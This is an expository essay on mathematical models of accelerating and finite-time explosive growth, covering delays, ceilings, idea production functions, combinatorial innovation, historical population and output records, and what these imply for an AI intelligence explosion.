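A falling doubling time does not prove that a singularity is approaching. If X starts at 2 and is squared once a year, its doubling time falls towards zero, but X remains finite at every point in time. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long initial training of a model) and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

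### Delays

One can also keep time continuous and make growth depend on capability a fixed time D ago:

dX/dt = f(X(t − D))

During the first interval of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values from before the start. These are finite, so X is finite at the end of the interval. The same argument applies to each later interval, so X cannot blow up at any date.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove this for a model in which AI systems do all the research on AI software but start work only after a deployment delay. They assume a current doubling time of 4.5 months and fairly strong returns to research. Without the delay, capability in their equation becomes infinite after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, growth is eventually double-exponential, and the logarithm of capability (roughly, the number of digits needed to write it down) doubles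 about every 6.4 months.

This protection holds only if all the feedback strong enough to cause a blow-up passes through the delay. Suppose growth is proportional to X(t)^q × X(t − D)^s, with q and s positive. If q is above 1, the undelayed factor alone causes a blow-up, because the delayed factor never falls below some positive value. In the model of Li and colleagues, the exponent on undelayed capability is below 1.

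A long average delay, however, does not prevent blow-up. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies growth that depends on a weighted total of all past values, with weights that fade exponentially into the past. If the growth rate is that total raised to any power above 1, the solution blows up, even when the average delay is long, because the most recent values always carry some weight. In AI research, a typical lag of three months would therefore not rule out a blow-up if some improvements took effect immediately.

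### Solomonoff's research community

Ord illustrates shrinking rounds with the idea behind Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed can reach infinity in a finite time without doubling each generation. If the first generation of computers takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite, though the first twenty generations take about 7 years and the first million about 29.

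Solomonoff's own equations include human researchers and a budget. C is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and equals 1 at the start, when everyone in it is human. Computing power per dollar is x, which also starts at 1. R is annual spending on AI computers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price. Then

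dC/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = AC

The constant A is log(2)/4, or about 0.173, so that people working without AI double x every four years. To combine the equations, note that the growth rate of Rx is AC, and that Rx is dC/dt. The rate of change of dC/dt is therefore AC × dC/dt, which is also the rate of change of AC²/2. So dC/dt equals AC²/2 plus a constant, and the starting values fix the constant:

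dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, the right-hand side is always positive and eventually grows like C², so C reaches infinity in finite time. Osgood's integral gives the date as (2/A) × arctan(s)/s, where s = √(2R/A − 1). When 2R is less than A, s is √(1 − 2R/A) and the hyperbolic arctangent replaces the arctangent. These dates are slightly earlier than the ones Solomonoff printed, which Sandberg repeats.

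| R | Solomonoff's figure | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The gap is about a tenth of a year each time, possibly because Solomonoff solved the equation in numerical steps, and it doesn't affect his argument. The budget matters surprisingly little. Cutting it by a factor of 100 delays the blow-up by only 17 years. At low budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long human researchers take to make computing ten times cheaper.

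Solomonoff used R = 0.1 in his forecast. He estimated that in 40 years, ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would cost $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the blow-up date.

In the equations, C passes 2 after 5.3 years, 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9 years, so most of the hundredfold growth happens in about the last year. When C is 10, computing power per dollar has to double every five months, and when C is 100, every two weeks. Solomonoff noted that past improvements had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. His forecast relies on the part of the curve where the equations are least believable, because it is hard to see how anyone could design such a technology and build factories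 for it in two weeks, however many researchers were available.

### Ceilings

If there is a highest attainable level K, the usual correction to exponential growth is the logistic equation, where g is the initial growth rate:

dX/dt = gX(1 − X/K)

Sandberg applies the logistic model to knowledge. If the universe contains only a finite amount of useful knowledge, each discovery leaves less to find, and the total levels off at K. With g = 0.1, K = 1,000 and X starting at 1, the curve stays within 10% of an exponential until X is about a tenth of K, so someone observing the first 40 years would see almost no sign of the ceiling. Growth is fastest after 69 years, when X is half of K, and slows from then on.

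Ord lists several possible ceilings on growth, some much higher than others. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Well below that level, growth might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. It might also stop because the training data lack certain information, especially knowledge that people don't put into words. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, since different explosions could end at different levels.

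A limit on energy does not by itself rule out a blow-up. Jafari and colleagues split the growth rate into two factors. The first is the rate at which a facility can process information, which electricity, cooling and bandwidth restrict. The second is how much progress the system gets from that processing, which depends on its capability. They prove that a cap on processing prevents a blow-up, but only if the second factor passes Osgood's test for safety, for example by growing no faster than capability. If the second factor grew as the square of capability, the modelled capability of an AI system in a data centre with a fixed power supply could still become infinite in a finite time.

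Limits on growth can also rise. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which faster-than-exponential growth leads to a resource shortage and then collapse unless an innovation raises the limit. After each such innovation, the next cycle starts with a larger city, which reaches a crisis sooner. The city therefore needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals, and the intervals add up to a finite time. Growth can approach infinity only if something that takes time can happen arbitrarily fast, which is the same obstacle Ord identifies in AI research.

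### A shortest possible round

Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

A minimum generation time limits the growth rate rather than the level. Suppose no doubling in the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … can take less than three months. Speed still rises 16-fold in the first 3.75 years, then keeps doubling every three months, which multiplies it by 16 each year. After two more years, it is 4,096 times its starting value, compared with about 7 times if every doubling had taken two years.

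Ord expects an intelligence explosion to follow a similar course if each round improves capability by a constant factor. Human researchers first produce exponential growth at their own pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. On this view, super-exponential growth would end once the rounds stopped getting shorter, even if capability were still far below its ceiling.

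Training time is the most obvious candidate for the minimum. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms on fixed hardware. It would not stop progress from accelerating, because better algorithms can also shorten the training runs. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, the explosion takes about three times as long if training runs initially last 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially last 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, it lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in the methods. The conclusion also depends on training runs continuing to shrink. If they stopped shrinking at, say,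 a week, Ord's final exponential would begin at that point.

### Why a false infinity can still be useful

Some economists reject on principle any model in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg cites a paper in which a description of knowledge is plausible only if knowledge is never infinite at a finite future date and never zero at a finite past date. In the equation dX/dt = gX^p, the first requirement rules out p above 1 and the second rules out p below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies, in line with his comparison to theories of gravity, that such a simple model need not hold for all time.

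Adding a ceiling to the earlier example supports him. With p = 2 and a ceiling of 1,000, the equation becomes

dX/dt = 0.1X²(1 − X/1,000)

| X | Year reached without a ceiling | Year reached with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 9.02 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| 500 | 9.98 | 10.05 |
| 999 | 9.99 | 10.13 |

The model without a ceiling wrongly predicts that growth reaches infinity, but its dates are right to within two months for levels up to 999. Its blow-up date is also close to when the real curve is steepest. An exponential with the same initial growth rate wouldn't reach 100 until year 46. If the ceiling were only 3, however, the model without a ceiling would fail within a few years, so it is useful only when the ceiling is far above the starting level.

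Engineers treat cracks in the same way. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues give the example of an aircraft wing with a crack of known length. In the growth equation the crack becomes infinitely long, which is impossible in a real wing. But maintenance crews need to know when the crack will reach the edge of the wing, and the equation can help them estimate that.

### Speed without an explosion

Growth can cause many of the same problems without accelerating. Ord considers a trajectory X(t) that AI speeds up to X(10t). The curve keeps its shape, so an exponential stays exponential, but each year now brings a decade of progress at the old pace. A company three months ahead of its rival has a lead equal to two and a half years at the old pace, and five years of progress at that pace happens during a six-month safety review.

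Forethought expects a century of progress in a decade even without a feedback loop, and even if the supply of computing power stops growing in the near term and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now. Solomonoff likewise worried about a hundredfold increase in the scientific community. He asked readers to imagine inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year. He wrote that people had struggled to use nuclear energy wisely even with decades to adjust to it.

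## How existing knowledge speeds or slows the search for more

The growth exponent decides whether a model blows up, but so far its value has been an assumption. To justify a value, a modeller needs an account of how researchers turn existing knowledge into new knowledge. Economists usually write this as the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of technology, which corresponds to W in Moravec's scheme. L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponents λ and β describe the contributions of extra researchers and extra knowledge, respectively.

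### From Romer to Jones

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, used the simplest version, with λ = 1 and β = 0:

dA/dt = δLA

Here A is the number of designs for new goods, and L is the education and training that researchers bring to their work. Romer compared an engineer of his day with an equally educated one from 100 years earlier. The later engineer gets more done because other people have solved many design problems in the meantime. All engineers can benefit at once, since one person's use of a design doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

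With a constant number of researchers L, the stock of knowledge A grows exponentially at the rate δL, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result". He chose the formula partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

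Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen greatly since the Second World War while economic growth had not sped up. His version allows the exponents to take other values. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, as when two teams make the same discovery. If β is above 0, researchers find the easiest ideas first, and later ones are harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat. They have removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

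With a constant number of researchers, the solution for any β other than 0 is

A^β = A₀^β + βδL^λ t

The table shows what this implies if A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| β | A after 50 years | Growth rate in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 2.9% |
| 0 (Romer) | 148 | 10% |
| −0.5 | infinite from year 20 | none |

For any positive β, growth slows but never stops if the number of researchers, L, stays constant. If L grows by n% a year, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, 4% annual growth in the number of researchers leads to 2% annual growth in A.

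Growth can be faster if technology increases the supply of researchers, as in Kremer's population model. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, and A reaches infinity in finite time whenever λ is greater than β. In a model Sandberg describes, research also uses capital, such as laboratories and machines, and the economy reinvests part of its output. Even with a fixed population, A can then reach infinity in finite time if the exponents on capital and existing technology add up to more than 1.

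The formula treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This weakness matters more for AI than for economic history because software makes it easy to add huge numbers of mediocre researchers.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested Romer's version directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In Romer's equation, research productivity is the constant δ.

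"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research productivity had fallen sharply in every area it examined, including computer chips, crop yields, medicine and individual firms. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen by the same factor. Across the US economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

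Research productivity can fall steeply even when β is small. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β rise by the same factor. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies chip density by about a million, while research effort rose 18-fold, so β/λ is log(18)/log(1,000,000), or about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio at about 3 for the whole economy. Relative to the progress they brought, ideas for better chips were therefore much easier to find than ideas for raising productivity in general. Chip research productivity fell steeply mainly because the technology advanced so much.

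One dispute is over what counts as an idea. Equitable Growth's short commentary *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on the measure the economists chose, but questions why that measure should be the benchmark. The measure counts equal percentage gains as equal output. In absolute terms, each chip researcher now adds over 50,000 times as many components per unit of area each year as in the early 1970s. Percentages are the right measure for testing whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, as Romer's equation implies, but they don't show that the average researcher has fewer ideas.

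Duplication could also explain part of the fall. If λ is 0.5, duplication cuts output per researcher by a factor of 4.2 when the number of researchers grows 18-fold. Fishing out would then account for the remaining factor of 4.2. The data on chips aren't enough to separate the two effects.

A third difficulty is that studies of established products may miss research that creates new ones. Someone measuring research on vacuum tubes in the 1950s would have seen diminishing returns just as transistors were taking over. Kurzweil expected this pattern to continue. The figure for the whole economy includes new industries, but it relies on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that labour and capital don't account for, which reflects much besides new ideas. None of these objections explains how a constant number of researchers could have kept chips improving at the same rate, so the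 basic finding still holds, but the size of β is much less certain.

These data come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Tadepalli keeps β constant when AI takes over some of the work, so in that model AI adds research effort without making ideas easier to find. If AI also changed how researchers search, past estimates of β could be a poor guide to its future value.

### New ideas as combinations

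The comparison with fishing assumes that the supply of undiscovered ideas is never replenished. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) assumes instead that researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Thomas Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. The bulb then became a component of later inventions, such as desk lamps and headlights.

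The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. A set of n ideas gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to n²/2 when n is large. If researchers tried each pair at a constant rate and a fixed share of attempts worked, dA/dt would be roughly proportional to A², and A would reach infinity in finite time, like the hyperbola with p = 2.

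Real researchers have little reason to repeat failed experiments, so the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which they test each pair of ideas once and 1% of pairs yield a new idea. A stock of 100 ideas grows to 149, then 210, 319, 607 and 1,939, and reaches almost 19,000 in the next round. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds before it accelerates sharply.

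The explosion requires a large enough starting stock, about 50 ideas in this example. If researchers start with 40 ideas and the same 1% success rate, the first round adds about eight and the next about three. The process stops at around 55 ideas, because researchers have then tested every pair.

### The TAP equation

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Rocketry, for example, brought space stations within reach. Kauffman and several colleagues turned the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into an equation that allows combinations of any size:

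M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

M is the number of distinct items, such as tools or species, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yields something new.

If every combination of two or more items works and nothing disappears, M, the number of items, grows from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. With a low success rate, M stays almost flat for a long time before it shoots up. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues explain why the change is so sudden in *The TAP equation* (2022). Each new item at least doubles the number of available combinations, because it can replace one of the parts in any existing combination. Each further item therefore takes at most half as long to appear as the one before.

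In the simulations, the explosion comes much sooner when there are more items at the start. If one combination in 10,000 succeeds at each step, two items take about 7,800 steps to explode, but ten take only 20. Larger combinations may be harder to make work, but if each extra component cuts the success rate by a constant factor, this only delays the explosion. Losing items rarely prevents it either. With two items and a 1% success rate, the explosion comes after 85 steps if no items are lost. A loss rate of 0.5% per step exactly balances growth. At 0.4999%, the explosion still comes, but after 686 steps. At slightly more than 0.5%, all the items eventually disappear.

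If combinations of all sizes are equally likely to succeed, then in continuous time dM/dt is proportional to 2^M. This is Moravec's computers-only equation in different units, so M reaches infinity at a fixed date, as *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) confirms. But in this model, each new item multiplies the number of combinations instead of the speed of computers.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which discoveries happen at random. They proved that if no items disappear, the number of items is certain to reach infinity in finite time, even if only pairs can combine. The expected time to reach infinity is the sum of the average waits for each new item, much as in Osgood's test. In one example that starts with ten items, it is about 242 units, with a standard deviation of only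 12.

The explosion is therefore quite predictable from the success rates, but not from the curve alone. Cortês and colleagues also let single items produce improved versions at a rate of 1% per step, while one combination in a million succeeds. M then grows exponentially for about 210 steps, reaches about 17 and explodes, with essentially no warning during the exponential phase.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In its account, people had tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a sudden takeoff was certain to happen somewhere eventually, without any special cause such as English institutions or religion. But the equation gives every combination a fresh chance of success in every period, however often it has failed before. If each combination gets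 only one trial, a society can get stuck, as in the example with 40 ideas, so takeoff is no longer certain. Institutions or contact with other societies might then decide whether it happens.

### The burden of knowledge

A combination of ideas is of little use to a researcher who doesn't know the ideas being combined. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. People respond by training for longer and specialising more narrowly, so they need larger teams to combine their knowledge. Jones found evidence of this in records of individual inventors.

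Romer's distinction between designs and skills explains why the burden of knowledge falls on people. A design outlives its inventor and takes almost no effort to copy. A skill such as adding is lost when its owner dies, and teaching it to a second person takes as much effort as teaching the first. Solomonoff noted that later machines can copy the first one's memory, so this difference largely disappears for AI systems. An AI system can also learn many specialties at once, which should reduce the need for teams. This would lighten the burden of knowledge but would not reduce fishing out, because knowing all the existing research does not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

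Machines would still have to find the relevant facts. Moravec remarked that searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation, and how much this matters depends on the link from knowledge to computing power. Suppose that computers produce all new knowledge and that the cost of each discovery rises in proportion to W. If V = exp(W), the blow-up still happens, because computing power rises much faster than the cost. If V = W, the two cancel and knowledge grows only linearly. A good index might reduce the cost to 1 + log(W). With V = W and W starting at 1, this gives

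W = exp(√(1 + 2t) − 1)

which grows more slowly than any exponential. After ten units of time, knowledge has grown 36-fold, compared with 22,000-fold if searching cost nothing extra. A modest search cost can therefore end exponential growth in Kurzweil's basic model but cannot prevent the blow-up in Moravec's.

### When there is too much to try

Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since there are more than enough potential ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this by adding a price to the earlier example. If testing a pair costs $1 million, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. In round five there are fewer than 2 million untested pairs, so testing them all would take less than a tenth of that output. In round six there are more than 150 million, too many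 to test in a year even with all of it.

In Weitzman's model, extra ideas stop speeding up the search once researchers have more combinations than they can try. If a fixed share of tests succeeds and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on testing, growth eventually becomes exponential. Growth can also stop if combining ideas gets steadily harder, or become infinite if it gets easier. The TAP equation doesn't limit how many combinations can be tested. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors restrains growth, but leave it for future work.

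Weitzman's result implies that how fast machines gain knowledge depends on how many combinations they can test. If a computer can run the tests, dW/dt is proportional to V, as in Moravec's computers-only case, and having many combinations to test is not enough by itself to cause a blow-up. If testing a combination requires growing a crop or building a chip factory, faster computers help much less.

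The value of a successful test may also decline. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) models ideas as varying in quality rather than as either useful or useless. A light bulb, for example, is valuable because it is better than a candle. Suppose that the quality of combinations follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of all combinations exceed 0, about one in six exceeds 1, one in 3.5 million exceeds 5, and one in 10^23 exceeds 10.

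With n ingredients there are about 2^n combinations, and the quality of the best one is roughly proportional to √n. Quality therefore doubles whenever the number of ingredients quadruples, so exponential growth in ingredients produces exponential growth in quality. This matches the steady growth of the past century without invoking limited resources, but it assumes that researchers can pick out the best combination without testing the others.

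If each candidate has to be tested, progress is much slower. Reaching a quality of z takes roughly exp(z²/2) tests, so quality improves exponentially only if the number of tests grows double-exponentially. If the number of tests grows only exponentially, quality rises as the square root of time. Even the double-exponential growth in computing power that Kurzweil describes would then produce no more than exponential progress.

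Good judgement about what to test could make up some of the difference. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind, and AI systems may be able to ignore them in fields too large for any person. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2018 model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which researchers get worse at sorting through combinations as the number grows, and progress slows without stopping. Agrawal and his colleagues argue that any AI system would eventually face the same difficulty, so AI would only postpone the problem. Just 266 ideas have about 10^80 possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office's detailed classification has more than 150,000 categories.

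## What long-run records show

If people produce ideas, and better ideas allow more people to live, population should grow faster as it gets larger. World population did this for most of history, which makes it the longest available test of the equations for accelerating growth.

### A date for infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* entitled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might do the opposite, since they can communicate and combine their efforts against nature. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

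L = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

L is world population and t is the year. The curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, with a growth exponent of 2.01, and it typically missed population estimates by about 7%. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when the curve goes to infinity. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and half a year by late 2025.

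The exact day, November 13, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian Alan MacEachern (2026), takes the underlying argument more seriously. Von Foerster believed that people could keep escaping the famines and diseases that hold other species in check, so they would have to limit births deliberately.

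| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | about 470 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. MacEachern told Gibbs that the fit began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But growth had already fallen short in the 1980s, when population grew by 1.8% a year and the formula required 2.4%. Because population had started the decade well above the curve, the total still seemed to fit for years after growth stopped accelerating.

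On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The UN projects growth of 0.83% this year (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026), less than half the 1960s rate. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group chose an equation that seemed plausible and fitted the data. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived almost the same curve from two assumptions about technology. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: technology limits how many people the land can feed. Kremer writes total output as

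Y = A L^α

where A is technology and the amount of land is fixed. The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore A/L^(1−α). Whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back, so L^(1−α) stays proportional to A. Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is one third. L is then proportional to A³, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

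His second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everyone can use the result. This is the idea production function with the whole population as researchers, λ = 1 and β = 0:

dA/dt = gLA

The constant g is research productivity per person. Technology grows at the rate gL, and population grows three times as fast:

dL/dt = 3gL²

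L = L₀/(1 − 3gL₀t)

This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity when t = 1/(3gL₀).

Growth remains faster than exponential even if new ideas become considerably harder to find as technology advances. With β above 0, the growth exponent for population is 2 − β/3. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, β is 1 and the exponent falls from 2 to 1.67. Growth becomes exponential at β = 3, roughly the value Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern American economy.

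Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates for 37 periods since one million BC. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and it was close to zero when population was close to zero, as expected under the model. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the years included and the weight given to each. Three other sets of population estimates and separate figures for Europe, China and India gave similar results.

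He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had built cities and developed calendars. Australia, populated by hunter-gatherers, was third. Tasmania was fourth and lacked the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

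Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, and a tiny population can die out for reasons unrelated to invention. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it can't show how strong that link is or whether growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration stopped. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves quickly, income rises above subsistence and stays there. Richer parents eventually have fewer children. Better technology then no longer leads to a larger population, even if people go on producing ideas as before. Heylighen, whose argument Sandberg summarises, thinks the feedback between population and technology may have changed rather than ended, because parents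 now invest more in each child and better-educated children contribute more to technology.

### Smooth acceleration or separate eras

The same history can look like a few long periods of steady growth. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides two million years of world output into eras of hunting, farming and industry, with estimated doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. In this account, growth stays roughly constant for a long time and then jumps to a rate more than a hundred times higher, rather than speeding up gradually as the economy gets larger.

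Kremer's population table fits Hanson's model better than a hyperbola for the farming era. Population rose from 50 million to 425 million between 1000 BC and AD 1500, so hyperbolic growth would have meant a more than eightfold rise in the growth rate. Instead, growth was slower after AD 1 than in the thousand years before. Over the whole period, population doubled about every 810 years, close to Hanson's figure for output. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death could explain part of the shortfall from the hyperbola, but not the flat population from AD 200 to 400.

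Hanson's estimate of 6.3 years for the industrial doubling time fits the record less well. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, three times as long. In one version of his model, industry complements farming, which makes the transition between them gradual, so 6.3 years seems to be the doubling time that the industrial mode was approaching rather than one that the world economy has sustained.

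He suggested, weakly by his own account, that another mode might appear within a century. If it were faster than industry by the same factor as industry was than farming, or farming than hunting, output would double every 9 to 16 days. This forecast extrapolates from two transitions. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings. If every later mode did the same and were a hundred times faster than the one before, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time, and output would again blow up.

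David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treated the irregularities as chance. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and regarded departures from it as separate errors. In Roodman's model a shock changes everything that follows, so that an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Leaving out the random shocks and depreciation, his equation for world output y is

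dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" fits a growth model to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BC. It estimates the model's parameter B at 0.55, which means that the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to the power 1.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the percentage growth rate by 46%. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from the previous observation. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, and its estimated probability of no explosion was about one in 10^69.

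That tiny probability assumes the model is right. Roodman accepts that its forecast conflicts with the laws of physics and with two centuries of fairly steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. Recent growth has also been too slow for the forecast. In the simplified equation, the time left before the blow-up is 1/(B × growth rate). Reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7%, which would put the date near 2070 even if acceleration resumed at once.

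Roodman nevertheless regards steady growth as harder to explain. If every input to production, including technology, depends on past output, his equations almost always give accelerating growth or decline rather than a constant positive growth rate. In one simulation, the economy explodes around 1800 if technology, capital and education all start at 0.03117, but sinks into permanent poverty if they start at 0.03107. Ideas becoming harder to find would restore stability only if β reached 10, because capital and education also grow with output here. Roodman's version of the calculation by Bloom and colleagues gives 4. He suggests reading the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that a large acceleration and a collapse are both possible.

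The slowdown since the 1960s might be temporary. Roodman notes in an account for the funder Coefficient Giving that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation. But none of those slowdowns came from prosperous parents choosing small families, so they are weak evidence that this one will end the same way.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Kremer's world population estimates for dates before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and a single growth rate covers the 275,000 years before 25,000 BC. Kremer argues that the errors in these early growth rates must be tiny in absolute terms. Whatever the exact population, annual growth before 10,000 BC averaged less than 0.001%, compared with 0.07% between AD 1 and 1600 and 2% in the 1960s. The data are therefore good enough to show that growth sped up enormously, but they are much less able to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from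 a series of jumps.

Figures for ancient output are even less reliable. In *Estimating World GDP* (1998), the economist Brad DeLong took population figures from Kremer and estimated income per person before 1820 from assumptions, including that income had always had the same relationship to population growth. Hanson relied mainly on DeLong's series, so he and Kremer used largely the same data, and their agreement that growth accelerated should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

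Roodman shares some of these doubts. Commenting on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he wrote that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may offer no more insight than verbal debate. He still thought it important to specify how the errors arise, because any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if a researcher can add an unspecified error to it.

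### Computing power

Records of computing are much better but cover only about a century. Moravec's data on 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 support Kurzweil's claim that doubling times shrank over the twentieth century. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

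Kurzweil's double exponential fits the twentieth century better than the years since. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch examined 470 graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI systems run. Between 2006 and 2021, calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, a roughly 64-fold improvement over 15 years. Annual doubling would have given about 33,000-fold. The comparison is inexact because Kurzweil and Moravec plotted general-purpose computers, not graphics processors, but the choice of chip is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

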